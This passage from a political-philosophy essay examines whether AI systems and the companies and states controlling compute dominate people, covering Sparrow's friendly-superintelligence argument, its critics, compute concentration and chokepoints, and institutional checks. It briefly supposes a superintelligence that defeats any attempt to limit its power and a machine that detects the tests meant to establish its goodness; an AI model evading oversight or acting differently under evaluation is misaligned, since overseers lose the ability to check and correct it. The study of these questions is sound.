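The dominating party could also be an AI system. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers took control, people might, with luck, survive as their pets. Much of the later work on superintelligence has been about how to build systems that care about human interests.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, just as a kind owner's dog is still a pet. The superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and do it, but Sparrow says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that people can stop it if its reasons fail to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but they could not overthrow a system able to defeat any attempt to limit its power, so they would depend on its continuing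 to like them.

One proposed solution is to build a system that can never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that people would still be subject to the system's will if it had the power to harm them. He accepts that they would remain free if its design made acting against human interests impossible, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also shares others' worry about locking in mistaken goals.

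Pettit's theory is slightly less strict than Sparrow's conclusion suggests. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an internal restraint if it disables a person the way a phobia does. Someone whose terror of blood makes him unable to stab anyone differs from someone who has decided not to. A foreclosure guarantee would have to make a system unable to attack in the way the first person is.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument would also count against God. An all-powerful and perfectly good being could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could vote it out or face it as an equal. Anyone who would be glad for such a God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also considers whether the loss of freedom might not be so bad.

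A believer could accept that God dominates people and still think the domination worth accepting. Sparrow would then be right about domination but wrong to treat it as decisive. People who expect a friendly superintelligence to cure most diseases might accept its domination for similar reasons. But the comparison relies on God being perfectly good by definition. Engineers would have to establish a machine's goodness through tests, which the machine might detect.

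Gädeke would probably resist the comparison. She regards domination as a relation of status between human beings, and deliberately sets aside the case of a god or an alien so powerful that it needs no social support. The companies and governments that control AI systems are human institutions, so the charge of domination applies to them without any assumptions about superintelligence.

### Who owns the compute

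Owners of concentrated compute can have power over others even if no model they run can hack anything. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which covers 500 AI supercomputers, is the best public count of who has this compute. In March 2025, companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from about 40% in 2019. The United States hosted about 75% of it, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since. Unless they are badly wrong, though, most countries depend on someone else's machines.

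A chip owner who cuts off a hospital system that depends on rented chips interferes with what the hospital was already doing, while one who declines to rent to a new customer does not. The owner's power over a customer depends on how quickly the customer could switch suppliers. If an outage costs a health service $1 million a day and switching takes a week, the owner can inflict a loss of about $7 million. If switching takes two years, the loss is about $730 million, and the health minister has a reason to avoid displeasing the owner.

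*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments can take over this power from companies. Global networks tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone uses, because sharing a hub is cheap and convenient. A state that has legal authority over a hub and agencies able to exploit it can collect information about everyone who passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut people off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

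Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. Banks built the network to make payments easier, but after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used its records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure and new European rules, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

A large cloud provider is a similar hub. Its home government might demand records of what foreign customers do with the chips they rent, or order the provider to stop serving them, as Washington did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Washington could issue that order whether or not Anthropic wanted power over its foreign customers, and without having planned for it when the company was founded.

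Some other governments can push back against Washington because companies in their countries are essential to making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A country that only rents compute has no such leverage. Farrell and Newman's account therefore supports the charge of domination most strongly in the case of countries that depend on the network and control no part of it.

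### Why domination is not the same as a threat

A threat assessment estimates how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Domination depends on what would happen if the holder chose to do harm, however unlikely that choice is. In the hospital example, if the friendly company's yearly chance of turning hostile fell from 1% to 0.001%, the threat would shrink by a factor of a thousand. But the hospital would be just as defenceless, so Pettit would find as much domination as before.

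An actor can also be a threat without dominating anyone. A small hacking group that hates a country and gets through its defences once in a hundred attempts can be a serious threat, but it doesn't dominate the country, because the authorities hunt its members and it can't get its way whenever it likes. Two hostile states with secure nuclear arsenals may threaten each other constantly without either dominating the other.

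Lovett and Pettit's definition of domination concerns voluntary interference, so a company's risk of losing control of its agents adds to the threat it poses but not to its domination of anyone. The same is true of the risk of theft, although an outsider who stole the model might gain dominating power of his own if he were secure enough to keep it.

Complaints about threats and complaints about domination call for different responses. Someone who reports a threat is asking for protection from likely harm, which in an extreme case may include force. If the complaint is domination, they are asking for a say over the other party's power, and bombing a data centre wouldn't give them that. A country that destroyed a rival's compute because it resented being at the rival's mercy might end up dominating the rival instead.

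### Checks that would end it

A holder's domination ends only if someone else can stop the holder or the people at risk can resist. Being kind doesn't end it, and neither does publishing a policy that the holder is free to rewrite. Selling the model to a kinder company wouldn't help either.

For a company's fellow citizens, the most familiar check is a regulator or court that ordinary people can call on and that can inspect the company, forbid a use and punish disobedience. An auditor who can only write reports is a weaker check. Foreigners need more than this, such as a treaty that lets their governments challenge an order before an independent body. The stronger state also needs a reason to obey that body's ruling, which the escrow of chips proposed by Patell and Guest would provide.

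Better defences reduce the holder's power even without its consent. Fixing security flaws in software leaves a hacking model less able to break in, and a customer with a second supplier is less dependent on its cloud provider. The customer might insist on a contract that requires a year's notice before the provider cuts off service, although the provider's government could override the contract.

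Acquiring a matching weapon is a worse solution. Gädeke notes that a victim who carries a gun may deter a mugger without gaining equal standing in a society that still excuses muggings. Two countries whose AI models can black out each other's power grids may be more equal than before, but each still depends partly on the other's restraint, and a third country without such a model depends on the restraint of both.

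Any institution strong enough to restrain the leading AI states could itself come to dominate others. An international inspectorate able to shut down any large data centre would have more unchecked power than any company has now, unless its member states could overrule it, replace its officials and keep some data centres running without its permission. Those limits would make it less able to stop a determined state, so its designers would have to leave some unchecked power with either the inspectorate or the states.
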